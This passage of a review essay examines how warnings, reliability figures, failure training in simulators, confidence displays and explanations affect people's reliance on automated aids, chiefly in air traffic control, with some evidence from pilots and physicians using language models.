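| Effect of the warning | Correct proposals accepted (of 900) | Wrong proposals accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 810 | 90 |
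| General distrust | 540 | 60 |
| Better discrimination | 792 | 40 |

General distrust cuts both wrong and correct acceptances by a third. People become more reluctant to accept proposals, but no better at recognising bad ones. The drop in wrong acceptances would look like a success if researchers counted nothing else.

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two effects. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two acceptance rates after each is converted into a z-score, its distance in standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Both rates are 90% without a warning and 60% with general distrust, so d′ is zero in both cases. With better discrimination, the rates are 88% and 40%, which convert to z-scores of 1.18 and −0.25, so d′ is 1.43. General distrust changes only response bias, a separate measure of the overall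 readiness to say yes.

General distrust can be worthwhile. In the table, it prevents 30 wrong acceptances but causes 270 needless refusals, or nine for each error avoided. That may be acceptable if a refusal takes the controller half a minute and an accepted error could bring two aircraft dangerously close, but not when the controller has no time to spare.

This way of scoring responses works for advice that people accept or reject. When a conflict probe misses a conflict, there is no advice to reject. Discriminating then means checking the radar display more closely when a miss is more likely, so researchers need to know where people look as well as what they find. Someone who looks more often at everything, and so neglects the radio, has become warier without learning where the tool is weak. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure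 detection and scanning behaviour*, considered both scanning and detection for automation whose reliability depends on the context.

People can say they trust a tool less and still follow its recommendations, so a questionnaire about trust can't show on its own that a warning has worked.

### Disclaimers on AI advice

The most familiar such warning is now the line under a chatbot's answer saying it may be inaccurate. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people about short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. The participants, most of them highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings.

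Trust was high throughout, averaging 3.94 on a 1-to-5 scale. On the same scale, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 for small type, 3.26 for the banner and 3.40 for bold type. The disclaimer's position had no statistically significant effect.

People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 even for paragraphs that had no disclaimer, so the question can't have mainly measured the disclaimer's effect.

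Todkar also suggests that people overlook familiar banners, because the AI paragraphs' rating was 3.11 with the banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. People may well stop noticing such banners, but a difference of 0.01 in this survey is no evidence that they do.

One respondent wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Dzindolet and colleagues found a similar effect with their explanations. A single comment shows only that someone can react this way, but developers should look for this reaction when they test a warning on users.

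A more basic limit is that nobody in the survey had to act on the advice. It measured what people said about their trust, so it can't show whether disclaimers reduce acceptance of wrong advice, let alone whether they do so without reducing acceptance of correct advice.

Like any general warning, a disclaimer that is the same under every answer doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so it can't directly help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It could still help by prompting them to check, if they have the time and know what to check against.

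### Stating how often the tool is right

A reliability figure is more specific than a disclaimer, but people can misuse it. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, describe a laboratory study by Wiegmann (2002) in which some participants agreed with the automation about as often as they had been told it would be right. For example, if told it was 80% reliable, they agreed with it about 80% of the time.

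Users do badly when they agree with a tool only as often as it is said to be right. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task, and the user can't tell when. A user who always agrees is right 80% of the time. A user who hears the 80% figure and therefore agrees on a random 80% of occasions is right only 68% of the time, with 64% coming from following correct advice (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% from rejecting wrong advice (0.2 × 0.2).

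Disagreeing with an aid is useful only if people can tell when it is wrong, and an overall reliability figure doesn't help them do that. Woroch and colleagues concluded that they should describe reliability in words in their own experiment.

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) showed that a reliability figure can be useful for a different purpose. The simulated aid was meant to prevent soldiers from firing on their own side. It could identify a friendly soldier with a working transponder, but it classed everyone else as "unknown", which might mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. Each of the 24 participants worked with aids of different reliability, and the experimenters told half of them how reliable each aid was.

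The researchers measured reliance by how much participants' response bias shifted when they used the aid. Participants who knew the figures adjusted their bias more appropriately to the aid's reliability than those who did not. An overall figure is suited to this adjustment. A soldier should need less further evidence when nearly all unknown targets are hostile than when a third of them are friends, though the figure can't identify which ones are friends.

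The same study found that participants who trusted the aid's answers more also relied on them more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not correlate with how much they relied on it. Instructors therefore can't tell whether people will use the correct reliability percentage just by checking that they remember it.

Stating the error rate of a very reliable tool has another problem, because controllers also judge the tool by their own experience. They may read in a manual that the probe misses 1 conflict in 1,000, but conclude from their last 50 shifts that it misses none. Psychologists have found that people decide differently when they read a probability than when they learn it from experience, which is called the description-experience gap. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) examine this gap for phishing warnings, whose users also have to judge how far to believe an alert, in *The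 description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. Controllers get both kinds of information, and they keep gaining experience long after they have read the manual.

### Telling people in which situations the tool fails

Many of a tool's failures are systematic, so people could in principle learn when to expect them. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) had 60 command-and-control teams, each with one person and two software agents, detect and respond to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. Knowing the agents' reliability significantly affected how operators corrected inappropriate recommendations, and experienced operators accepted fewer inappropriate ones than inexperienced operators did. Both findings concern behaviour, which is better evidence than a trust rating. But a count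 of wrong acceptances doesn't show whether the same people also rejected more good recommendations.

The experiment by Woroch and colleagues comes closest to comparing a specific statement of limits with a general one, and its task resembles traffic flow management. The 16 participants worked at the FAA's technical center and had no experience with flow management tools. In each of ten scenarios, a storm closed the planned route of five flights, and participants had four minutes to choose one of six other routes for each flight. A route was worth up to about 1,000 points, depending on the weather, congestion and delay. Looking up the details of a route took three seconds.

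Participants also had to report overloaded sectors and sort messages. They had 8 of these side tasks in a quiet scenario and 20 in a busy one.

In eight of the scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three for each flight. When it was reliable and recommended a single route, that route was the best for four of the five flights and the second best for the fifth. When it was unreliable, its recommendations never included the best route.

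All 16 participants learned that the tool's reliability would vary from scenario to scenario, which amounts to a general warning. Eight also saw three slides explaining how to predict that reliability. According to the slides, the tool used one of two algorithms, each of which did better on the flights it was made for. They described one as developed with United Airlines for eastbound flights from San Francisco to Denver, and the other as developed with JetBlue for westbound flights from New York to Chicago. Before each scenario, the screen showed the algorithm and the flight direction. This group also had a reference card.

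The extra slides made no difference in quiet scenarios, but the group that had seen them scored significantly higher in busy ones. The two groups had performed alike without the tool, so a difference in ability probably does not explain the higher scores.

A rough calculation suggests that workload mattered because it left participants less time to check the alternatives. With one recommended route already on the screen, looking up the other five routes for each of the five flights takes 75 seconds in total. If each side task takes eight seconds, a participant has 176 seconds left for rerouting in a quiet scenario, which is enough to look up everything. In a busy scenario, only 80 seconds are left, and waiting for the details to appear would take up almost all of that time, so it becomes valuable to know whether the tool is worth following.

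The average scores in this comparison were all between about 4,000 and 4,300 out of a possible 5,000, so the specific information raised scores by less than 8%.

### Did they reject the bad advice, or accept the good advice faster?

The informed group may have scored higher partly because they checked less. Woroch and colleagues suggest that these participants knew when they could rely on the tool and so did not have to examine every option as thoroughly. If the main benefit had been avoiding bad recommendations, the informed group's advantage should have been larger when the tool was unreliable. Woroch and colleagues report no significant effect of that kind on the scores, though with eight people in each group, they could easily have missed one.

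That would still be an improvement, because people can spend the time saved on the cases that need it. But regulators who ask for a statement of limits usually have a different benefit in mind, and saving time doesn't show that people catch more errors.

The participants' ratings do suggest that the informed group was better at telling when the tool was reliable. On a ten-point scale, they rated its performance 7.2 when it was reliable and 4.0 when it was not. The others rated it 5.5 and 4.8, so they had barely noticed the difference, even though they received detailed feedback on every route after each scenario. The informed group also reported relying on the tool much more when it was reliable, while the others reported relying on it about equally throughout.

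Overall, the informed group said they were more likely to use a suggested route (6.6 against 4.8). Information about a tool's weaknesses raised reliance here, as it did among the students at Cameron University. Unlike those students, these participants had learned when the tool failed as well as why, so they could rely on it more in the scenarios where that was justified.

Self-ratings are weak evidence of how much people relied on the tool. Participants rated their reliance after every reroute, averaging 5.14 in quiet scenarios and 5.16 in busy ones. At the end of the experiment, they rated their likelihood of using a suggested route at 4.8 when they were not busy and 6.6 when they were. They remembered, or believed in, a large difference that barely appeared in their earlier ratings.

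The conditions were also easier than those in a control room. The tool was unreliable in half of the scenarios that used it, so participants had good reason to remember the rule. The rule covered every scenario in which the tool was unreliable, and the screen showed everything participants needed to apply it. In a control room, some conditions, such as a badly forecast wind, are not labelled.

The FAA does not seem to have made much use of the idea. Woroch and Zingale (2019) write in a follow-up, *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, that current computer-based training materials for traffic managers do not commonly explain how to predict a tool's reliability. They therefore left this information out of their second experiment, which compared two ways of teaching people to use the same rerouting tool. Eight new participants only viewed slides, while eight from the first experiment had also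 practised with the software between slides. The hands-on practice improved scores in the first practice scenario but not in the experiment itself. Groups this small can't show that the teaching method is unimportant, but the results make it less obvious that an agency needs an elaborate course to tell people when a tool fails.

### From volunteers to controllers

The students and FAA staff in these experiments were new to the task, and most of what they knew about the aid came from the researchers. Controllers already know the traffic and often the tool, which could make a statement of the tool's limits either more or less useful to them.

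Learning that a recommendation is doubtful could help controllers more than novices, who may have no better idea. If there is time, a controller can project the two aircraft's tracks or choose another altitude.

A statement of a tool's limits could be less useful to controllers because they may already know what it says. The field research described earlier found that British controllers learn many of a tool's edge cases from colleagues and their own experience. Controllers may also discount what the statement says about the tool's strengths. Woroch and colleagues expect experienced traffic managers to prefer strategies that have worked for them before and to ignore recommendations that don't fit these, even when they are busy or the tool's solution is better. For such people, the most valuable part of a statement might be the list of situations in which the tool does better than they do.

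Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, studied air traffic controllers who used a tool to detect conflicts in a real-time simulation. The tool was very reliable in normal situations but less reliable in Free Flight scenarios, in which certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. The idea was that training might prevent misplaced trust when reliability varies this predictably.

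This limit is more realistic than one tied to an algorithm identified only by a letter. It follows from how the tool works, since software that predicts positions from flight plans will be wrong about aircraft that don't keep to them. A controller can also see on the radar display that an aircraft has turned off its route. But the controller has to notice the turn, and is most likely to miss it when the tool has not flagged the aircraft.

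## Experiments that trained operators to expect failures

A warning gives operators a reason to check a tool, but no experience of finding it wrong. Instructors can provide that experience by making the tool fail in a simulator. Researchers in Berlin measured the added effect of this experience by comparing people who only heard that an aid could fail with people who also saw it fail.

### Hearing about a failure and meeting one

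*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically regulate oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure, but occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. A diagnostic aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. The operator orders the repair and controls the subsystem by hand until it works again. The operator also has to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol that appears at unpredictable times.

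Operators can check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the last four minutes. Each reading stays hidden until they click on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer logs which readings they checked. The researchers also worked out which readings are needed to verify each diagnosis. This partly answers the objection by Moray and Inagaki, who argued that researchers need a standard of proper checking before they call operators complacent.

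The participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded. They spent four hours learning to find faults by hand and came back another day to learn to use the aid. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid detected all ten faults for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the others. The experimenter gave the second group feedback to make sure they knew about the misses.

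Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The second group had also been monitoring more closely, calling up an average of 19.1 readings a minute in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, against 14.4 in the other group.

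Both groups had heard the same warning, yet most participants were still unprepared for a miss. The warning may have helped somewhat, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison. Each group had about a dozen students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference at the tenth fault is too large to attribute to chance.

The aid also missed the thirteenth fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 22% overlooked it, compared with 18% of the others, so a single real miss had apparently taught them what the others learned in training. This supports letting controllers experience their first miss in a simulator rather than at work, where two real aircraft would be converging.

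### Practice with one kind of failure does not prepare people for another

The aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Students whose training had included faults that the aid missed made this error about as often as the others. These students had learned to look for faults that the aid didn't report, but not to doubt its diagnosis of the faults it did report.

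In earlier work with the same kind of simulation, published in 2006 and 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey made the aid give wrong diagnoses during training. Students who had seen these errors later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that the aid might fail. But when the aid showed no fault, the students who had seen errors did not monitor the plant any more closely than the others.

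Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of participants followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is about 5 of 24 people, too few for a useful comparison of the two groups' errors, so the evidence that this training worked comes mostly from how much participants checked the aid's diagnoses. The share who followed wrong advice also ranged from 21% to 74% across these experiments, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how often controllers would do it.

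A centre that uses both a conflict probe and a resolution tool would need at least two exercises. If the probe misses a crossing pair in the simulator, controllers may start searching for conflicts more often, yet still accept a proposed resolution that sends an aircraft into the path of a third aircraft. None of these experiments tested whether controllers who have seen the probe miss a conflict because of a bad wind forecast are better prepared for one it misses because a colleague had not entered a clearance. If they are not, the centre would need an exercise for nearly every line in its statement of limits, and would have none for undiscovered failures.

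### How long the effect lasts

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues varied how long the aid worked properly before it failed. The 88 engineering students used a version of the same simulation in which the aid carried out the repair itself once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

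| Correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one | Students with no earlier failure who followed it | Students with an earlier failure who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. Manzey and colleagues conclude that experiencing a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. The errors alone are weak support for this, because nearly all of the difference comes from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. Among those who had seen 20, the students without an earlier failure made three errors and the others made two.

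That could mean the effect had worn off, but the numbers are too small to tell. Even if the effect had not faded at all, chance alone would put both errors among the students with an earlier failure in the longer session about a quarter of the time.

The checking data are stronger. Over the 20 correct diagnoses, students who had experienced the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink significantly. The first group's trust recovered over roughly the same 20 diagnoses, so someone who had asked them only about trust would have concluded that the lesson was wearing off, even though they were still checking almost everything.

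Twenty correct diagnoses, the longest delay in this experiment, took two hours. That corresponds to one shift for the controller in the earlier example, who met 20 conflicts per shift. The controller's tool missed 1 conflict in 1,000, so the next miss is on average 50 shifts away. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to compress into hours what takes months or years at work.

IFATCA's committees recommended training for automation failure at least once a year, but these experiments can't show whether that is often enough. A provider could find out by training a large group of controllers together and later having the automation miss one problem in a simulator session. A third of the controllers would have that session after one month, another third after three months and the rest after a year.

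### Checking without taking anything in

Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis in that experiment. Six had skipped at least one reading they needed, which is ordinary complacency. The other five had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five students could not report them correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower than normal. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

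The first experiment in the same article gave similar evidence. Of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed a discrepancy. Those who missed the error spent no longer on each reading than usual.

This is a problem for any procedure that consists of looking at something. A controller following a rule such as "check each proposal against the weather display and nearby traffic" can end up looking at the displays without taking in what they show before pressing "accept". An instructor who judged trainees by whether they opened the right displays would have passed 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, and five of the 11 in the second. It would be better for the instructor to hide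 the display afterwards and ask what was on it. Trainees probably also need exercises in which the check turns up an error, since otherwise they practise only opening the displays and looking at them.

### Whether people give up on an aid they have seen fail

The students who searched for camouflaged soldiers distrusted even a reliable aid after seeing it make mistakes. Trust also fell sharply among the Berlin students after the aid made one wrong diagnosis, but they responded by checking its diagnoses more completely. This seems to have taken little extra time, since their verification time did not differ significantly from that of the other students.

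Students who had seen the aid miss faults were no more suspicious of its diagnoses, so they did not lose trust in the whole device. The equivalent in a control room would be a controller who searches for unflagged conflicts after a miss but still acts promptly on alerts. Distrust isn't guaranteed to stay this limited, because an older study by Muir and Moray, which Bahner and colleagues cite, found that it can spread from one function of a system to another. Bahner and colleagues also did not measure how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, which would be the most direct sign of disuse.

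Abandoning an aid can increase errors even when the aid is only modestly helpful. In Skitka's report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, participants with an aid responded correctly to 88.67% of events when it was working, and participants without one responded correctly to 83.68% of the same events. If such an aid failed once in 100 events, someone who stopped using it would get about five more events wrong and avoid at most one error.

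Overchecking is a milder form of the problem. The aid in the Berlin simulation missed two faults in ten during training, 200 times the failure rate of the tool in the earlier example. Trainees who assume the real tool fails as often will check too much. Students who experienced misses called up about a third more readings than the others. For a controller who already spends 45 minutes per shift on independent searches, the same increase would add about 15 minutes. The extra time may be worthwhile on a day when winds are badly forecast, but it is hard to justify on every shift. Instructors can reduce the risk by telling trainees that the exercise packs years of failures into an afternoon, and by setting each failure in the conditions that tend to produce it.

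### Lessons about automation bias, and the second pair of eyes

Simulator time is expensive, so an agency may prefer to teach people about automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), comparing two-person crews with people working alone under different instructions. Training on automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

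This is probably because a recommendation, even a wrong one, reminds people that they were trained to verify it. When the aid misses something, nothing prompts them to check. Article 14 of the AI Act also fits commission errors better than omission errors, so a developer who met its awareness requirement with a course on automation bias might do almost nothing to help controllers catch conflicts that the aid misses.

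The reduction in commission errors is also unreliable. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, all the students had been told to cross-check the aid, but about three quarters still followed its wrong diagnosis.

In the abstract of their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey state that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, but the drop in commission errors that Skitka and colleagues found is evidence that training has some effect. After later experiments, Manzey and his co-authors suggested that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

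The crews did no better than people working alone. They were as likely to overlook events that the aid had missed, and as likely to follow wrong directives that other information contradicted. If one operator overlooks 40% of the events an aid misses, two who search independently should both overlook only 16%, so the crew members can't have been searching independently. Perhaps both relied on the same aid, or each left the checking to the other. The group studied professional pilots as well as students, and automation bias persisted in crews despite explicit training to verify the automation.

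Air traffic control relies on a second person in many places, from the planning controller in a sector team to the two-stage human check in the FAA's SMART. At Zurich, a second controller could have handled the delayed Airbus, which would have been a great help whether or not either controller was prone to automation bias. But the crew studies are evidence against assuming that two people who see the same recommendation on the same screen provide two checks. To get a more independent check, a centre could have the second person assess the traffic before seeing the tool's recommendation. It would have to test whether that works, because these experiments did not.

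### Practice without a pattern to learn

In the FAA experiment by Woroch and colleagues, novices rerouted flights around storms. Before the experiment began, all 16 participants practiced with an unreliable tool. Its recommendations were poor in one practice scenario and good in the next, and afterwards the participants saw how every route would have scored.

Even so, the eight participants who had not seen the slides on when the tool fails barely noticed during the experiment whether it was reliable. They had experienced plenty of failures but could not work out the rule behind them. People can learn from experience that a tool makes mistakes without learning when it makes them. The slides stated the rule, so in this case describing the tool's limits gave participants information that practice had not.

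Participants scored lowest when the tool was unreliable and they were busy. Bad recommendations lowered scores less when participants had few side tasks. Failure exercises should therefore take place in heavy traffic, because people may recover from the same failure in a quiet session without learning anything.

The experiment also compared one recommendation with three. When the tool was reliable, participants did better with one. Woroch and colleagues advise offering several when the tool is less reliable, but scores in that condition did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports this advice only weakly.

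Their conclusion that training on a tool's strengths and weaknesses has a "big impact" under high workload also needs some qualification. The group that saw the slides did better only in the busy scenarios, and its advantage across all the scenarios with the tool was not significant. The experiment could not show whether the slides would lead people to abandon the tool, because nobody could switch it off. The researchers deliberately removed that option, since people who turn off a tool after losing trust in it never see it do well again.

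Woroch and colleagues want to repeat the study with traffic managers, and they expect experience to matter. Newer staff might respond much as the novices did. Experienced managers may need training focused on situations they seldom encounter or where the tool is faster than they are.

In the follow-up, Woroch and Zingale expected hands-on practice to beat slides alone, but in busy scenarios the participants who had only viewed slides scored higher. They had tested the two groups at different times and suspect that the later one may simply have been better at the task. They also point to the feedback after each practice scenario. The slides-only group did worse in the first scenario but had caught up by the second, much as the Berlin students did after one real miss. In both cases, people may have learned more from seeing how their own decisions turned out than from the lesson beforehand.

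Woroch and Zingale recommend that the FAA build such feedback into its computer-based courses and let trainees set their own pace. Air traffic specialists who reviewed existing courses with the research team had complained that some narrated slides advanced too quickly for them to take in a new idea.

### Physicians trained in AI

Most of these participants were students or novices. Physicians are more like controllers in that they have years of expertise to weigh against a computer's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The physicians had all been trained in AI and could choose whether to consult a large language model. The trial compared physicians who were shown erroneous recommendations with physicians who were shown error-free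 ones. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the model was ChatGPT-4o.

The design measures how much wrong advice lowers trained physicians' accuracy, but without an untrained group it can't show how much the training protected them. If accuracy fell by ten points, it might have fallen by twenty without the training, or by the same ten.

An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, because all 60 participants had received training that covered language models specifically. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six short cases to assess and tested whether a behavioural nudge, a small prompt meant to change how people act, reduces automation bias. The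 nudge would add to the training, so the trial does not test the training itself. To measure the training's effect, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to trained and untrained physicians.

The 2025 trial also compared physicians who received bad advice with physicians who received good advice, rather than with physicians who received none. Part of any drop in performance would therefore come from lacking the help that the other physicians received. Metzger and Parasuraman's comparison with manual work is a better guide to whether controllers would have been safer without a faulty aid.

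The physicians in the trial were in a similar position to a controller who receives a proposal from a resolution tool, since both are professionals who can judge the advice on its merits and reject it. But the controller has to decide while two aircraft on crossing tracks get closer and other pilots keep calling, whereas a written case doesn't change while the physician thinks. The physicians also knew that each case needed a diagnosis, while a controller whose conflict probe has missed a conflict doesn't know there is a problem to look for.

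## Showing a tool's limits during the work

A written limit, or a failure practised in a simulator, helps only if the controller remembers it when the situation arises. Designers can avoid depending on memory by showing the limit on the display. This is easy when a tool is off, as the conflict alert was at Zurich, but harder when the tool is running and is less likely than usual to be right.

### Pilots who could see an aid's confidence

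McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display for a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others received continually updated information about its confidence.

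The pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. When their first response to the ice didn't work, they were more likely to reverse it.

Reversing a recovery matters because ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, and the two recoveries are nearly opposite. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power for a wing stall, but usually has to pull back and retract the flaps for a tailplane stall. A pilot who has started the wrong recovery needs to abandon it quickly, and low confidence in the aid's diagnosis is a reason to do so. The display may therefore have helped pilots after they had acted, as well as when they were deciding whether to follow the aid.

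The benefit may not carry over fully to air traffic control. A pilot can feel within seconds whether a recovery is working, but a controller who turns an aircraft may have to wait minutes to see whether the turn was enough. By then there may be less room for a second attempt.

### How a tool can be confident and wrong

A confidence display is useful only to the extent that the number it shows is accurate. In many machine-learning tools, a neural network gives each possible answer a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a tool gives a left turn a score of 4, a right turn 1 and no change 0, the left turn gets 94%.

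That figure compares the left turn with the other two options. It does not measure whether the traffic resembles anything in the training data, and unfamiliar traffic can even raise it. A network computes its scores largely by multiplying and adding its inputs, so an input far outside the usual range can push the scores further apart. If two aircraft are closing much faster than any pair in the training data, and all the scores double to 8, 2 and 0, the left turn's percentage rises to 99.7%.

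Developers can compare the confidence percentages with results. A figure of 95% is accurate on average if 95% of the proposals shown with it are right, but it can still be far off for a particular group of cases. In this invented example, the display shows 95% for all 1,000 proposals.

| Traffic | Proposals | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 950 | 931 | 19 |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 20 | 30 |
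| All | 1,000 | 951 | 49 |

The display passes the developer's test because 95.1% of the proposals are right, but most of the proposals made in unfamiliar traffic are wrong. A controller who relied on the display to decide what to check would have no reason to check those proposals first, and might even be reassured by the number and skip a check they would otherwise have made.

One remedy is separate software that estimates how much the current traffic differs from the training data. If it flagged 80% of the unfamiliar cases and 5% of the familiar ones, it would flag about 88 proposals, and checking them would reveal about 25 of the 49 errors. Checking 88 randomly chosen proposals would reveal about four. But the developer has to decide what counts as unfamiliar and may overlook a difference that matters.

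A percentage shown beside each proposal gives the controller no warning when the tool proposes nothing. For the two crossing airliners, the conflict probe calculated that they would pass 5.7 miles apart and left them off the alert list. But an error of half a minute in one aircraft's arrival at the crossing changes that distance by about 2.8 miles. The probe could list the pair with a range of 2.8 to 8.5 miles. It could also mark any aircraft whose ground speed on radar differs from the speed the probe calculated from the wind forecast, which would have pointed the controller to the actual problem.

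The range would add clutter. To allow for the same error everywhere, the probe would have to list similar pairs of aircraft that it expects to pass within about 7.8 miles of each other, instead of 5. Most of the additional pairs would be harmless. Marking only the aircraft with unexpected speeds would probably add less clutter.

### Explaining advice to controllers

An explanation can give a controller more to judge than a percentage can. The European research project MAHALO tested explanations of machine-generated solutions to conflicts, and whether controllers respond better to solutions in their own style. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report results for 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after excluding two others because of faulty data.

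Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled the routine work and proposed a heading change for each conflict. The researchers varied the source of the advice and the amount of explanation.

| What varied | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | The controller's own earlier solutions | The group's earlier solutions | A calculation that aimed for safe separation and short detours, whatever controllers preferred |
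| Explanation | A line showing the new heading | The line and a diagram of safe and unsafe headings | The line, the diagram and a text that included the intended distance between the aircraft |

Every controller worked with all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios. They could accept the advice or change it, and in Sweden they could also reject it.

The researchers used machine learning to produce the group's advice and the optimised advice, but they had too little data to train a stable model of each controller. They instead based the personal advice on patterns they found in each controller's solutions. Most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way each time, so attributing a "personal style" to each was partly a simplification.

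More explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure. If anything, controllers responded less favourably as the explanation grew. The source of the advice did matter, but its effect varied. In one scenario, the Italian controllers agreed most with the optimised advice, while in another the Swedish controllers agreed least with it. This may be because the optimised advice in Italy came early and aimed for about 7 miles between the aircraft, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10.

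MAHALO is poor evidence that personalised advice reduces workload. Workload differed significantly between the sources of advice in only one of the four combinations of country and scenario, and even there no two sources differed significantly. With four such tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

The study by Westin and colleagues provides no evidence about trust. It measured acceptance, agreement, similarity to the controller's own solution, understanding, workload, response time and changes to the distance between aircraft. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary in the European Commission's database of research results, does list trust among the project's planned subjects of study.

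Controllers differ in how much distance they like to leave, and the fuller explanations made it easier to see how much the software's advice would leave. When they saw more explanation, controllers who normally left a similar distance to the software tended to respond to the optimised advice as well as before or better, while the others generally responded less well. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the first group typically left the planned distance unchanged, while the second typically changed it by about 2.6 miles.

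The explanation therefore seems to have helped controllers recognise advice they disagreed with, as an explanation should. But they were judging the advice against their own preferences, and both a controller who prefers 10 miles of separation and one who prefers 7 keep the aircraft legally separated. The experiment compared different solutions to a conflict, so it can't show whether the same explanations would help controllers notice a dangerous one.

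### Acceptance and good judgement

Westin and colleagues had expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. They came to see greater acceptance as the wrong goal, because an explanation should make controllers more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept poor advice. So if controllers accept a tool's advice less often once it includes explanations, that may be a good sign, unless it reflects only general distrust.

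Much research on personalised advice nevertheless treats acceptance as the aim. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), published in *Aerospace*, reviews 16 studies and concludes that controllers tend to accept more advice when it matches their own way of working. In one of them, controllers accepted 77.8% of advice that matched their style and 66.7% of advice based on another controller's decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

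Even if the difference is real, it might not be an improvement, because a familiar style could make controllers more willing to accept right and wrong proposals alike. If that happened and 100 of every 1,000 proposals were wrong, the 111 additional proposals they accepted would include 11 wrong ones.

Personalised advice is also less likely to expose a controller's mistakes. A controller often checks a proposal by asking "would I have done this?", and a tool that imitates the controller will pass that test even when both are wrong. Suppose a controller and a tool each choose a bad solution to one conflict in 50. Both will be wrong in one conflict in 2,500 if their mistakes are independent, but in one in 50 if the tool copies the controller perfectly.

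The survey warns developers that a system designed for high acceptance could become too persuasive, and notes that research on air traffic control has not widely considered this danger. Yet it also suggests giving controllers highly personalised advice at first, then gradually shifting towards more efficient solutions as they get used to the system. Controllers would then transfer the trust they built in one kind of advice to another. A centre that did this should at least tell controllers when the advice changes and let them practise judging the new kind.

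*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines based on MAHALO, concludes that controllers do not need an explanation as long as the system is doing the right thing. This is true, but it does little to help a controller who is trying to find out whether the system is right.

### The time it takes to read an explanation

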